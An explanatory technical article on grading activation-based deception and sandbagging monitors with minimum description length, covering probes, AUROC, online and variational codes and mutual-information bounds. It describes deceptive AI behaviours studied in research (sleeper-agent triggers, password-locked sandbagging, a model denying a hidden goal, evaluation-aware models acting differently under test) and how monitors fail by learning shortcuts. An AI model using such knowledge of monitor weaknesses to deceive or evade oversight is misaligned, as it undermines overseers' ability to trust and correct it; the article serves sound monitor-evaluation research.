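# Minimum description length and compression-based tests of what AI monitors detect

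## What an activation monitor is and how it can learn the wrong thing

An activation monitor is a classifier that reads the numbers a language model computes internally while it processes text. It flags signs in those numbers that the model is lying, hiding its abilities or otherwise misbehaving. Such monitors take little computing power to run and often score very well in tests. But a monitor can score well by detecting something trivial, such as the length of the text or the wording of the prompt. Minimum description length, a principle from information theory, gives another way to grade monitors. It counts the bits needed to send the correct labels to someone who already has the model's internal numbers, so it measures how easily the labels can be learned from those numbers as well as how accurately the classifier predicts them.

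Researchers don't yet know whether this count can distinguish a monitor that detects deception from one that relies on a shortcut. No published study appears to have computed it for a deception or sandbagging monitor, so most of the evidence is indirect. It comes from experiments on grammar, on shortcuts that researchers planted, and on monitors that researchers evaluated in other ways.

### Reading a language model from the inside

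A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, typically thousands long, called *activations*. The activations at one layer and position form a *representation*. Nobody assigned meanings to the individual numbers, so researchers have to work out what they encode.

A *probe* is a small classifier that takes a representation as its input and predicts a property of the text. The language model itself stays frozen while the probe learns. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the method to studies of linguistic structure, which asked whether a classifier could extract things like syntactic categories or sentence length from a layer's activations. (Sentence length will come up again.)

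The simplest common version is the linear probe. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant and σ is the squeezing function. The output p is the probe's estimate of the probability that the text is deceptive. Geometrically, w defines one direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along it h lies.

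To train a deception probe, a researcher collects transcripts, labels each one honest or deceptive, runs them through the language model and saves the activations. A fitting procedure then adjusts w and b until the probe's probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The researcher also has to choose which layer and token to take the activations from. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, for example, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) generally kept the earliest layer that gave the best score on validation data.

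Transcripts of deception are hard to obtain because models rarely deceive spontaneously, so researchers have to induce it. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tried two methods in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. One used simple role-playing scenarios. The other placed the same factual statement after an instruction to be honest in one transcript and after an instruction to be dishonest in another. Only the instruction differs between those two transcripts, so a probe trained on them could learn to detect the instruction rather than deception.

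A probe becomes a *monitor* when somebody uses it to flag unsafe behaviour. Other monitors include language models that read a transcript and rate how suspicious it looks. The argument for reading activations is that the text may contain no evidence. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, FAR.AI's deception team (2026) built a model that always works the word "incidentally" into its answers about physics. Unless it sees a password, the model convincingly denies having any such goal, so a monitor that only questions it gets a false denial.

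### Accuracy and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of transcripts that a monitor classifies correctly at a given threshold, the score above which it flags a transcript. Accuracy is misleading when one class is rare. If 10 in 1,000 replies are deceptive, a monitor that never flags anything is 99% accurate. For this reason, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) call accuracy inappropriate for such data in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*.

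Papers on monitors mostly report *AUROC* instead, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. That curve plots the share of deceptive cases the monitor catches against the share of honest cases it wrongly flags, as the threshold moves from strict to lax. The area under it is the probability that the monitor gives a random deceptive transcript a higher score than a random honest one. If three deceptive transcripts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two honest ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the monitor ranks five of the six deceptive-honest pairs correctly. It gets only one wrong (0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that the monitor ranks every pair backwards. Unlike accuracy, AUROC does not depend on how rare deception is. Richardson and colleagues simulated classifiers on data that ranged from evenly balanced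 to 99 negatives for every positive, and the AUROC held steady.

However, AUROC averages over thresholds that nobody would use. A monitor that watches millions of conversations needs a very low false-alarm rate, and a high AUROC does not guarantee good detection at such a rate. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents, one probe reached an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 18.9% of the deceptive runs when the threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of neutral turns. At 2%, it caught 56.8%. The probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested caught 95–99% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-alarm rate, on different data.

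### What the labels stand for

A probe has no concept of deception apart from the labels it trains on, so it matters what the labels record.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. A model that is merely wrong doesn't qualify. A model that researchers have fine-tuned to give wrong answers to any user called Alice probably doesn't either, because its behavior looks more like a conditioned response than an attempt to mislead her. Role-play is harder to classify. One prompt from MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, casts the model as a secret service agent who has to answer the President's questions about a security breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied by describing its own rigid posture and rush of adrenaline,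 as if it were writing a novel. The benchmark's rule would count that reply as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed the scenario was real.

People who build monitors usually settle for something easier to label. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) target "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false. For their training data, they infer the belief from the context. For example, a statement counts as a knowing falsehood if the model asserts the opposite of what a tool has just reported. Von Klinski and colleagues compare a statement with what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. Both definitions are sensible, but much broader than a plot to mislead.

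*Sandbagging* means deliberately performing below one's ability on a test. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, define it as a model concealing its true capabilities. To study it with known answers, they trained password-locked models to do badly unless the prompt contained a password. A model counted as a sandbagger only if the password raised its score by at least ten percentage points on at least one test. Other work induces sandbagging with a plain instruction. According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), the paper that coined the term used a system prompt instructing the model to answer wrongly wherever a correct answer might give away dangerous information. A probe trained on data like this may learn to recognise the instruction or the missing password.

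*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. It worries safety researchers because a model with this ability could behave well in tests and differently afterwards. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, describes the usual evidence as linear probes that separate benchmark questions from ordinary user requests. But the labels in such a data set record only where each prompt came from, not whether the model recognized it as a test.

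### How a shortcut arises

In an invented data set of 200 transcripts, half are honest and half are deceptive. The honest replies are 20 to 80 words long, while the deceptive ones are 120 to 300 because every lie includes a cover story.

Suppose the activations at the last token partly encode how much text came before. The fitting procedure can produce any direction that separates the two groups, and a direction that tracks length separates them completely. Every deceptive transcript then scores above every honest one, so accuracy is 100% and AUROC is 1. Testing on 50 held-out transcripts gives the same result, because they have the same gap in length.

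Suppose that after the monitor is deployed, the model deletes a user's files and, when the user asks about them, answers "No, the files are still there." The monitor gives this lie a low score because it is only six words long, but it flags an honest explanation of 200 words. On new data where lies and honest replies have the same spread of lengths, the AUROC would drop to about 0.5. It would drop to 0 on data where the lies are always shorter.

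Length is a *shortcut* here, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not the property the monitor is meant to detect. The activations may also contain a good representation of deception, but nothing in the training data would lead the fitting procedure to use it instead of length. Accuracy and AUROC on the same kind of data would not show which of the two the probe had learned.

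Real data sets have gaps like this. In Devbunova's raw data, the benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and the user requests 113. Devbunova resampled the requests until the lengths matched, and the probe turned out to rely on the multiple-choice layout instead. Hollinsworth and colleagues controlled their training set for length and number of messages. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a probe built from 16 pairs of prompts, matched in style, length and topic. These precautions help, but each works only against a shortcut that somebody has already thought of. von Klinski and colleagues point out that several earlier data sets left one in place, because the system prompt alone was enough to identify the label.

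### Three claims behind "the monitor detects deception"

People who say that a monitor detects deception can mean quite different things, which call for different evidence.

The weakest claim is decodability, which means that a classifier can recover the label from the activations. A good score on held-out transcripts is enough to establish it. The length probe above meets this standard because the label is decodable on that data.

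A stronger claim is that the activations add information, that they hold something about the label beyond the visible text. This needs some care. A model computes its activations from the text in front of it and from its own weights, so for one fixed model the complete text already determines them. Anything extra has to come from what training put into the weights, or from parts of the context that the monitor's text-only rival cannot see. (In a looser and more practical sense, the activations can also spell out something that a simple reader of the text would struggle to work out.)

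Two experiments show the difference. For the *AgentDecept* result above, the researchers ran transcripts written by a Gemini model through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and the probe read GLM's activations. GLM has no access to Gemini's activations, so a high score shows only that a capable reader can detect the deception from the text. Hollinsworth and colleagues instead compared two models that both deny having the same hidden goal, one truthfully and the other falsely. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts are structurally identical, but their monitor still separated them, so it must be using something other than the text.

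The strongest claim is that the model itself relies on the information the probe reads. Probing alone cannot establish this. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that researchers train the probe separately from the model, and nothing in the probe's training refers back to the task the model was performing. Barez and colleagues add that activations can carry leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. To test whether the model uses the information, a researcher has to intervene, for example by deleting the probe's direction from the activations and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. A null result is still ambiguous, because the model may store the same information in more than one place.

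Barez and colleagues think that detection doesn't have to meet that standard, since a safety filter has to flag danger but need not explain it. They cite a probe on a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers trained to misbehave whenever a trigger appears in the prompt. The probe picked out the triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99. Their argument is fair up to a point, but the suggested explanation for this result is that triggered and untriggered inputs lie so far apart in activation space that many different directions separate them. This leaves open whether the probe found the misbehaviour or just the trigger. A monitor that detects something the model needs in order to deceive is also more likely to keep working on lies nobody anticipated than one that detects a by-product. The evidence on description length therefore has to be assessed separately for claims about decodability, added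 information and use.

### Labels as a message

The invented transcripts can illustrate the compression idea if a sender and a receiver both have all 200 transcripts and their activations, but only the sender knows the labels. If the labels followed no pattern, the sender would need about one bit for each, or 200 in all. If they follow a simple rule, the sender can transmit the rule and let the receiver apply it, so the message is roughly as long as the rule. A convoluted rule makes the message longer, and a rule that amounts to memorising the answers is no shorter than the list of labels. The length of the message therefore measures how much regularity the probe can find and how simply it can be described. Voita and Titov proposed grading probes this way in 2020, and Barez and colleagues describe the change as a move from asking whether a probe can extract a property to asking how easily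 it can. The difficulty in the invented data is that "deceptive means longer than 100 words" is about as short as a rule can be, even though it describes length rather than deception.

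## How to compute the description length of labels

In the message set-up, each of the n examples has an input x, the representation of a transcript, and a label y, which records whether the transcript is deceptive. The sender has both, and the receiver has only the inputs, in the same order. The codelength is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit every label without error. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) used this set-up to measure how far image classifiers compress their training labels, and *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) applied it to probes. Both papers calculate the length of the message without actually sending it.

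### What one label costs

Suppose for the moment that both sides already have the same trained probe, which gives a probability p(y | x) for each possible label. The sender wants short codewords for probable labels and can accept long ones for improbable labels. But codewords compete for room, because the receiver can only tell where one ends if no codeword is the beginning of another. The codeword "0", for instance, rules out every other codeword that starts with 0, which is half of the possibilities. In general, a codeword of ℓ bits uses up a fraction 2^−ℓ of the room. If each label gets a share equal to its probability, its codeword has a length of

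ℓ = −log2 p(y | x) bits.

A label with a probability of 1/2 has an ideal code length of 1 bit. The length falls to 0.15 bits at a probability of 0.9 and rises to 3.3 bits at 0.1 and 6.6 bits at 0.01. A single codeword must be a whole number of bits long, but *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) explains that arithmetic coding, which encodes a whole sequence of labels together, comes close to the sum of their ideal lengths. Blier and Ollivier put the excess at no more than one bit for the entire message and ignore it.

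The n labels together cost

L = −Σ log2 p(y_i | x_i).

Apart from the unit, this is the cross-entropy loss that most probes minimise during training. Most software computes the loss with natural logarithms, so a researcher has to divide the total by 0.693 to get bits.

The benchmark is the uniform code, which needs no probe. It gives each of K possible labels a probability of 1/K, so the message costs n log2 K bits, or simply n bits when there are two labels. Voita and Titov define *compression* as this number divided by the measured codelength, so higher is better. (Blier and Ollivier report the inverse, which can confuse anyone who reads the papers side by side.)

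The uniform code is too easy to beat when one label is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 replies are deceptive. A code that assigns every reply a 1% probability of being deceptive, without using the activations, needs 81 bits, plus a few to state the rate. Its compression is about 11 or 12, even though it can't distinguish deceptive replies from honest ones. Voita and Titov mention this class-frequency code as a second trivial baseline. On realistic deception data, a monitor has to compress the labels better than this code does.

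### Sending the weights

So far the receiver has had the probe for free. In reality the sender trained it on the labels, which the receiver doesn't have, so the probe has to get across too. The most direct solution is a two-part code, in which the sender transmits the probe's weights θ and then the labels:

L_two-part = L(θ) − Σ log2 p_θ(y_i | x_i).

Weights are real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits, so the sender and receiver must agree on a precision. They can also agree on a prior α, a probability distribution over the weights. If the sender rounds each of the m weights in θ to steps of size ε, sending them takes L(θ) = −log2(α(θ) ε^m) bits.

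The two-part code quickly becomes long because it includes the model's parameters. A linear probe on 4,096 activations has 4,097 parameters, counting the constant. At the usual 32 bits each, they take 131,104 bits, while 1,024 binary labels take only 1,024 bits under the uniform code. Even at 4 bits each, the parameters take 16,388 bits. Blier and Ollivier did the same calculation for an image classifier with a million parameters and got about 200 times the length of the uniform code for CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. Even with published methods for shrinking trained networks, the weights alone took over 80 times as many bits as the uniform code.

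Most of that expense is waste, because many weights barely affect the predictions and the sender has no reason to specify them precisely. The *variational code* exploits this. The sender replaces the fixed weights with a distribution β over weights, narrow where the exact value matters and wide where it doesn't. The codelength is then

L_var = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β [ Σ log2 p_θ(y_i | x_i) ].

E_β is the average over weights θ drawn from β. KL(β ‖ α), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log2(β(θ)/α(θ)) over the same draws. It measures how much the sender's distribution β differs from the shared prior α.

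The bits-back argument justifies counting only this many bits. Suppose the sender also has an unrelated, random-looking message to deliver and uses its bits to draw the weights from β. Sending the drawn weights takes −log2(α(θ) ε^m) bits, as before. Once the receiver has decoded the labels, they can repeat the sender's training to find β, then use β and the weights to recover the bits that produced the draw. The receiver thus gets −log2(β(θ) ε^m) bits of the other message without any further transmission. Subtracting these from the bits used to send the weights cancels the precision ε and leaves log2(β(θ)/α(θ)). Averaging this over draws from β gives the divergence.

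Suppose the prior for one weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the probe works equally well whatever the weight is, the sender can leave β equal to α, and the weight adds no bits to the message. If the weight has to be 1, give or take 0.1, it adds about 3.3 bits. A probe with thousands of weights can therefore take few bits to send if only a few of the weights matter.

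A researcher finds β by minimising L_var with gradient descent, so training the probe also gives its codelength. Blier and Ollivier tracked L_var while they trained a network on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. With the true labels, L_var fell below the length of the uniform code, and about half of it was information in the weights. With random labels, L_var settled at the length of the uniform code and the weights held no information.

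The description length depends on which prior is chosen. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) describes an adaptive version in which the sender first transmits the prior's parameters and then proceeds as usual. This lets the prior fit the data while counting the bits needed to send its parameters.

### The online code

The *online code*, or prequential code, doesn't require sending the probe's weights, because the receiver can train its own probe on the labels that have already arrived.

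1. The sender and receiver agree on the type of probe, the training procedure (including when to stop), a random seed, and a series of cut-off points t_1 < t_2 < … < t_S = n.
2. The sender transmits the first t_1 labels with the uniform code.
3. Both sides train a probe on those t_1 examples. They use the same data, procedure and seed, so they end up with identical probes.
4. The sender encodes the next block of labels, up to t_2, with that probe's probabilities. The receiver has the same probabilities and can decode the block.
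5. Both sides train a new probe on all t_2 examples, use it for the next block, and carry on until the labels run out.

The total is

L_online = t_1 log2 K − Σ_s Σ_i log2 p_θs(y_i | x_i),

where θ_s are the weights learned from the first t_s examples, s runs from 1 to S − 1, and i runs over the block from t_s + 1 to t_(s+1).

After the first block, each label's probability comes from a probe that has not trained on that label. The online codelength is therefore a sum of held-out losses as the training set grows. A standard evaluation reports only the loss, accuracy or AUROC at the final training size.

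*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) describes the purest form of the online code, which retrains the model after every label. The sender encodes one label and updates the model on it, and the receiver makes the same update on an exact copy. Encoding labels in blocks approximates this procedure and saves computing time.

### An example with 1,024 labels

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a researcher has 1,024 transcripts, half honest and half deceptive, and two candidate representations from different layers of a language model. Probe A reads one representation and Probe B reads the other. A third probe relies on transcript length. The first 64 labels are sent with a uniform code, and each later block contains as many labels as all the earlier blocks combined.

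| Labels in the block | Probe has trained on | Probe A | Probe B | Length probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | nothing | 1.00 × 64 = 64.0 | 1.00 × 64 = 64.0 | 1.00 × 64 = 64.0 |
| 64 | 64 | 0.60 × 64 = 38.4 | 0.95 × 64 = 60.8 | 0.30 × 64 = 19.2 |
| 128 | 128 | 0.35 × 128 = 44.8 | 0.80 × 128 = 102.4 | 0.15 × 128 = 19.2 |
| 256 | 256 | 0.20 × 256 = 51.2 | 0.50 × 256 = 128.0 | 0.12 × 256 = 30.7 |
| 512 | 512 | 0.12 × 512 = 61.4 | 0.12 × 512 = 61.4 | 0.12 × 512 = 61.4 |
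| **Codelength (bits)** | | **260** | **417** | **195** |
| **Compression** | | **3.9** | **2.5** | **5.3** |

The three probes have very different codelengths, even though they all need 0.12 bits per label after training on 512 examples. Comparing only their final losses would miss this difference. Probe A already saves bits after 64 examples, while Probe B needs several hundred before it is much use. Whatever Probe A detects is easier to learn from its representation, so its code is 157 bits shorter than Probe B's.

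The length probe has the shortest code because a cut-off on length takes very few examples to find. A researcher who picked the representation with the best compression would therefore choose this shortcut, since the calculation doesn't take the meaning of the labels into account.

None of these codelengths is plausibly due to chance. Blier and Ollivier give a counting argument showing that, when coin flips decide 1,024 labels, no code has more than a 1 in 1,024 chance of encoding them in under 1,013 bits. Codelengths of 260 and 195 bits are therefore both strong evidence of a real regularity between activations and labels.

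### Data cost and model cost

At the end of the transmission, the receiver can train the same final probe as the sender without having received any weights, so some of the transmitted bits must have gone towards specifying that probe. To find out how many, Voita and Titov take the total codelength and subtract the number of bits the labels would have needed if the receiver had had the final probe from the start. In the example, this data codelength is 1,024 × 0.12 = 123 bits for all three probes. The remainder is the model codelength, which is 137 bits for Probe A, 294 for Probe B and 72 for the length probe.

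A learning curve shows this split. It plots the held-out loss, in bits per label, against the number of training examples, and the area under it is the codelength. If the labels are sent in blocks, the curve looks like a staircase. A horizontal line at the final loss divides the area in two. The rectangle below the line is the description length of the data given the model, and the area between the line and the curve is the description length of the model. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) uses the upper area to measure a model's complexity, so a model that needs few examples counts as simple, however many weights it has. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) computes the same area and notes that the loss curve of an old training run is enough to do so, but treats the result as a crude estimate.

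It is crude for at least two reasons. One is that each of the 64 labels in the opening block takes 1 bit to encode rather than 0.12, which adds 56 bits to the model cost of every probe in the example. Those 56 bits are most of the length probe's 72, and they come from the schedule rather than the probe.

The other is the choice of data for the final loss. Voita and Titov use the final probe's loss on its training labels. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) subtracts the same loss from the total codelength and calls the difference the *regret* of the online code. But a linear probe with 4,097 parameters can usually fit 1,024 training labels almost perfectly, so the data cost would be close to zero and nearly all of Probe A's 260 bits would count as model cost. Marty and colleagues avoid this by using the loss on held-out data, and the split above does the same. The total codelength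 is the same either way, so it's the safer number to report.

### Do the two codes agree?

Blier and Ollivier cite a textbook result that, with enough data and under strong assumptions, two-part, Bayesian and online codes all take about n H(y | x) + (d/2) log2 n bits. Here n is the number of labels, H(y | x) is the uncertainty about a label that remains once the input is known, and d is the number of parameters. Deep networks generally break the assumptions. The formula is also useless for a typical monitor, because with 4,097 parameters and 1,024 labels, its second term alone is about 20,000 bits.

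Blier and Ollivier computed both online and variational codes for image classifiers. On MNIST, the uniform code takes 199 kilobits, the best variational code took 22 or 24 (the paper gives both figures), and the best online code took 4.1. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding figures are 166, 89 and 45.3. They were surprised that the variational codes were longer than the online ones, because variational training minimises the codelength directly and ordinary training doesn't. The networks with the best variational codelengths were also worse classifiers. On CIFAR-10, they got fewer than 70% of test images right, compared with 93% for the network with the best online code.

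Blier and Ollivier did not identify the cause but suggested some possibilities. The search for β may not have found the best distribution. The family of distributions they searched, with an independent Gaussian for each weight, may have been too simple to come close to the ideal one. Or the ideal Bayesian code may itself be longer than the online code. They doubted that the prior was the cause, since several Gaussian priors gave similar results.

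The two codelengths were much closer when Voita and Titov graded probes on linguistic labels. For parts of speech in their first set of experiments, the codelengths differed by 6–17%, and the variational code was always shorter. Voita and Titov used a different variational method, with a prior that removes whole neurons from the probe, and they speculate that Blier and Ollivier's method caused the larger gap.

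That may be right, but neither paper tried the other's method, and the papers also differed in what they trained. Blier and Ollivier trained whole networks on raw pixels, while Voita and Titov trained small classifiers on representations that a language model had already computed. An activation monitor is much more like Voita and Titov's classifiers. However, most of their data sets had over 100,000 labels, and the gap between the codes was widest on the smallest data set, which had 6,851 training examples. There, one online code took 15.9 kilobits and the matching variational code took 11.5. Deception data sets are often even smaller, so the codes may not agree on them.

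Recent work mostly uses the online code. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, side with Blier and Ollivier and add that a variational codelength depends strongly on the prior and on the family of distributions. The online code is also more practical because it needs only an ordinary probe and its usual training script, whereas the variational code needs a Bayesian version of the probe and a different loss. However, the variational method that Voita and Titov chose shows which of the probe's neurons survive pruning, which can be informative.

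### Choices that change the number

Two researchers with the same activations, labels and type of probe can still report quite different online codelengths.

The block schedule strongly affects the description length. If the researcher in the example had used a single cut-off, sending 512 labels with a uniform code and 512 with a trained probe, Probe A, Probe B and the shortcut would all have had a description length of 512 + 61 = 573 bits. Early cut-offs make the code sensitive to ease of learning, so schedules usually start with small blocks and double. Blier and Ollivier started at 8 examples on MNIST and went up to 32,768. Marty and colleagues also increased their block sizes exponentially, because loss tends to fall steadily with the logarithm of the amount of data.

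Voita and Titov placed their first cut-off at 0.1% of the data and roughly doubled it each time until they reached the full set. This schedule doesn't suit small data sets. The first cut-off comes after 950 examples in a set of 950,000, but after only one in a set of 1,024. A probe trained on one transcript has seen only one class and may give the other a probability of zero. If the other class then appears, its label takes infinitely many bits to encode. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* mentions the standard remedy, which is to add a small pseudo-count for each class before any data arrive. Many programs instead clip probabilities at a tiny value. With a value of 10^−15, each such mistake adds about 50 bits, almost as much as the whole opening block in the example.

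Sun and colleagues used a different kind of schedule to test whether explanations of a language model's answer, given as importance scores for the words in its prompt, can be used to tell if the answer came from the prompt or from memory. Their probe was a small two-layer network that took the top few scores as input. They trained it on the first 10% of the data, then updated it in batches of 10 as they encoded the rest, and reported the average in bits per label. Comparing such an average with other researchers' results requires checking whether each figure includes the opening portion. Probe A, for example, averages 0.25 bits per label with the first 64 labels and 0.20 without them.

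The order of the examples matters most in the early blocks, where a lucky or unlucky draw of 64 transcripts can change the loss a lot. Researchers usually handle this by shuffling the examples several times and averaging the results. Sun and colleagues repeated the process on 10 reshuffles. Marty and colleagues averaged 10 runs, with different subsets and seeds, for training sets of up to 500 examples, and 3 runs for larger ones. When comparing two representations, it makes sense to use the same shuffles for both so that luck affects them alike. Not shuffling at all is worse, because the results then depend on how the file happens to be sorted. If it lists all the honest transcripts first, the early probes are trained without any lies. If it lists one scenario after another, each new scenario tests whether the probe's rule carries over from the earlier ones. That could be useful to measure,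 but it's a different quantity and the researcher should say so.

Retraining can take a lot of compute. Marty and colleagues used only small networks and simple images because each point on the curve requires training a new model from scratch. Retraining a monitor's probe takes little compute, since the probe is small and the activations are already on disk. The four training sets in the example contain 64 + 128 + 256 + 512 = 960 examples in total, fewer than the full data set.

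Regularisation, meaning any method that stops a probe from fitting its training data too closely, affects codelength more than it affects accuracy, because misplaced confidence greatly increases codelength. A probe that is right four times out of five and always reports 80% confidence needs 0.72 bits per label. If it is right equally often but always reports 99% confidence, it needs 1.34 bits, which is worse than guessing.

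Early probes are especially prone to this. A linear probe with 4,097 parameters can separate 64 examples perfectly, and without a penalty on large weights, fitting will keep pushing its probabilities towards 0 and 1. Blier and Ollivier saw the effect in one of their CIFAR-10 networks. Its predictions beat the uniform code after about 1,000 images, but its earlier predictions had used so many bits that its total code length stayed above the uniform code's until 5,000.

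*Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) reports codelengths much longer than the uniform code's. The paper tries to remove information about writers' age, gender and race from text representations, and uses the online code to measure what is left. Its probe was a small neural network with the default settings of the software library scikit-learn. For one two-way label on balanced data, the codelength was 1.97 bits per label, about twice that of the uniform code. Neither success nor failure in removing the information can explain this, since a sensible probe with no information would need only 1 bit per label. The most likely cause is that the probe was overconfident. The problem also appeared before any information was removed. On a set of dialogues, a probe for gender had a codelength of 1.46 bits per label,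 even though it reached an F1 score of 80, where guessing scores 50. When a codelength is longer than the uniform code's, the first thing to check is the probe's calibration.

A researcher can tune the regularisation, but has to count any bits the receiver needs to reproduce the choice. If the tuning uses only labels that the sender has already transmitted, the receiver can repeat it, so it adds no bits. If it uses labels that are still to come, the sender has to transmit the choice. For each block, Blier and Ollivier looked ahead to pick the best of up to ten stopping points for training, and counted the bits needed to transmit the choice. The CIFAR-10 codelength fell from 45.3 to 34.9 kilobits. Each choice took about 3.3 bits, so the total was negligible on that scale, but four such choices would add 13 bits to the length probe's 195. Similarly, picking the best of 32 layers after looking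 at all the labels adds 5 bits, provided the receiver has the activations from every layer.

Both members of a contrast pair, such as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' identical statements under opposite instructions, should go in the same block. If one falls in an earlier block, the probe trains on it before predicting the label of its partner, a nearly identical transcript with the opposite label. A flexible probe that memorises its examples will tend to give the partner the wrong label with high confidence, which lengthens the code. If the probe can recognise the partner and reverse the answer, the code gets shorter. Neither effect reflects how well the activations represent deception. Near-copies that share a label, such as ten replies to one prompt, should also go in the same block, because memorisation alone can shorten the code for them.

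Pairs also change the baseline. If the receiver knows that each pair contains one honest and one deceptive transcript, 1,024 labels carry only 512 bits, one for each pair. Against this baseline, Probe A's 260 bits are a compression of about 2, not 3.9. It is cleaner to encode each pair as a single choice between two arrangements. For a linear probe, the probability that the first transcript is the deceptive one is σ(w · (h_1 − h_2)), where h_1 and h_2 are the two lists of activations. Everything the transcripts have in common, including the topic and the statement itself, cancels out of this expression, but the instruction to lie remains because it is the one thing that differs.

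## What theory says a short code does and does not show

If a probe can encode labels in few bits, the representation must contain information about those labels. This theorem holds for every code and every kind of probe. Most conclusions people want to draw about a monitor are stronger, and require extra assumptions or different data.

### The mutual information bound

Suppose the transcripts and their labels are independent draws from one distribution q(x, y). The entropy H(y) is the average number of bits per label under the best code that ignores the activations. It is 1 bit if half of the transcripts are deceptive. As before, H(y | x) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. The difference is the *mutual information*,

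I(y; x) = H(y) − H(y | x).

Voita and Titov point out that no code can save more than this per label on average compared with the code that ignores the activations.

1. Take any code that the sender and receiver agree on in advance, and let L(y | x) be the length of the codeword for label y when the activations are x. Because codewords compete for room, the shares r(y | x) = 2^−L(y | x) add up to at most 1 for each x.
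2. Since L = −log2 r, the average codelength exceeds H(y | x) by E[log2 (q(y | x) / r(y | x))], which equals −E[log2 (r/q)].
3. The logarithm is concave, so the average of a logarithm is never greater than the logarithm of the average. The excess is therefore at least −log2 E[r/q]. Averaging r/q over the labels with weights q leaves the sum of the shares, which is at most 1, so the excess is at least zero and E[L(y | x)] ≥ H(y | x).
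4. Subtracting both sides from H(y) gives H(y) − E[L(y | x)] ≤ I(y; x).

The argument for a single label also applies to a whole message, so a code for n labels saves at most n × I(y; x) bits on average. Any bits used to describe the probe are part of the message, so they can only reduce the saving.

In the example with 1,024 balanced labels, Probe A's code took 260 bits, a saving of 764 bits, or 0.75 per label out of a possible 1. The bound holds on average, so a code can be shorter than the bound by chance, but with this many labels it is rarely shorter by much. Probe A's representation therefore carries roughly 0.75 bits or more about each label. By the same reasoning, the figure for transcript length, whose code took 195 bits, is roughly 0.81 bits or more. A short code is good evidence of decodability, the weakest of the three claims people make about monitors. A long code proves less,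 because the information may be missing or the probe may have failed to find it.

### Why mutual information cannot rank representations

Mutual information sets the limit, and Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that probing should mean estimating it directly. A probe's average loss on new data is never below H(y | x), so the probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest estimate. On this view, researchers should always use the best probe they can train, however complicated it is.

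Pimentel and colleagues then apply the *data processing inequality*, I(y; f(x)) ≤ I(y; x) for any function f, which means that computation can destroy information about a label but can't add any. A language model's activations are a function of the text, so they carry no more information about the label than the text does. If no two texts produce the same activations, someone with unlimited computing power could recover the text from the activations. The inequality then also holds in reverse, so the text and the activations carry equal information about the label. They consider the assumption of distinct activations mild, because there are vastly more possible lists of real numbers than sentences (they ignore rounding). The same argument applies to the activations at a single word, provided the model computes them from the whole sentence.

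If so, the true mutual information is the same for every layer of the model and for the raw transcript. It is also the same for an untrained network, as long as the network gives different texts different representations. Even a perfect measurement of mutual information would therefore not tell a researcher which layer represents deception best.

Real estimates do differ between representations, but for another reason. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT, a language model that computes a word's vector from its context, with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. BERT's vector determines which word it belongs to, so it can't carry less information than fastText's. Yet when they estimated information about parts of speech in eleven languages, the estimate for BERT was lower in six, including Turkish, where the difference was 4.2% of the total uncertainty. They attribute this to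 the difficulty of learning from a limited training set, and conclude that researchers should instead rigorously define how easy information is to extract.

### Limiting the reader

One such definition restricts what the reader of the representation can compute. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a family V of functions, such as all linear probes on a given layer. Each function f takes either the activations x or an empty input ∅, and returns a probability for each label. The uncertainty of the family is the lowest average loss that any of its members can reach:

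H_V(y | x) = min over f in V of E[−log2 f[x](y)].

H_V(y | ∅) is the same quantity for the empty input, and the *V-information* is the difference between the two:

I_V(x → y) = H_V(y | ∅) − H_V(y | x).

The family V must include functions that ignore the input, so that having the activations never makes predictions worse. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information.

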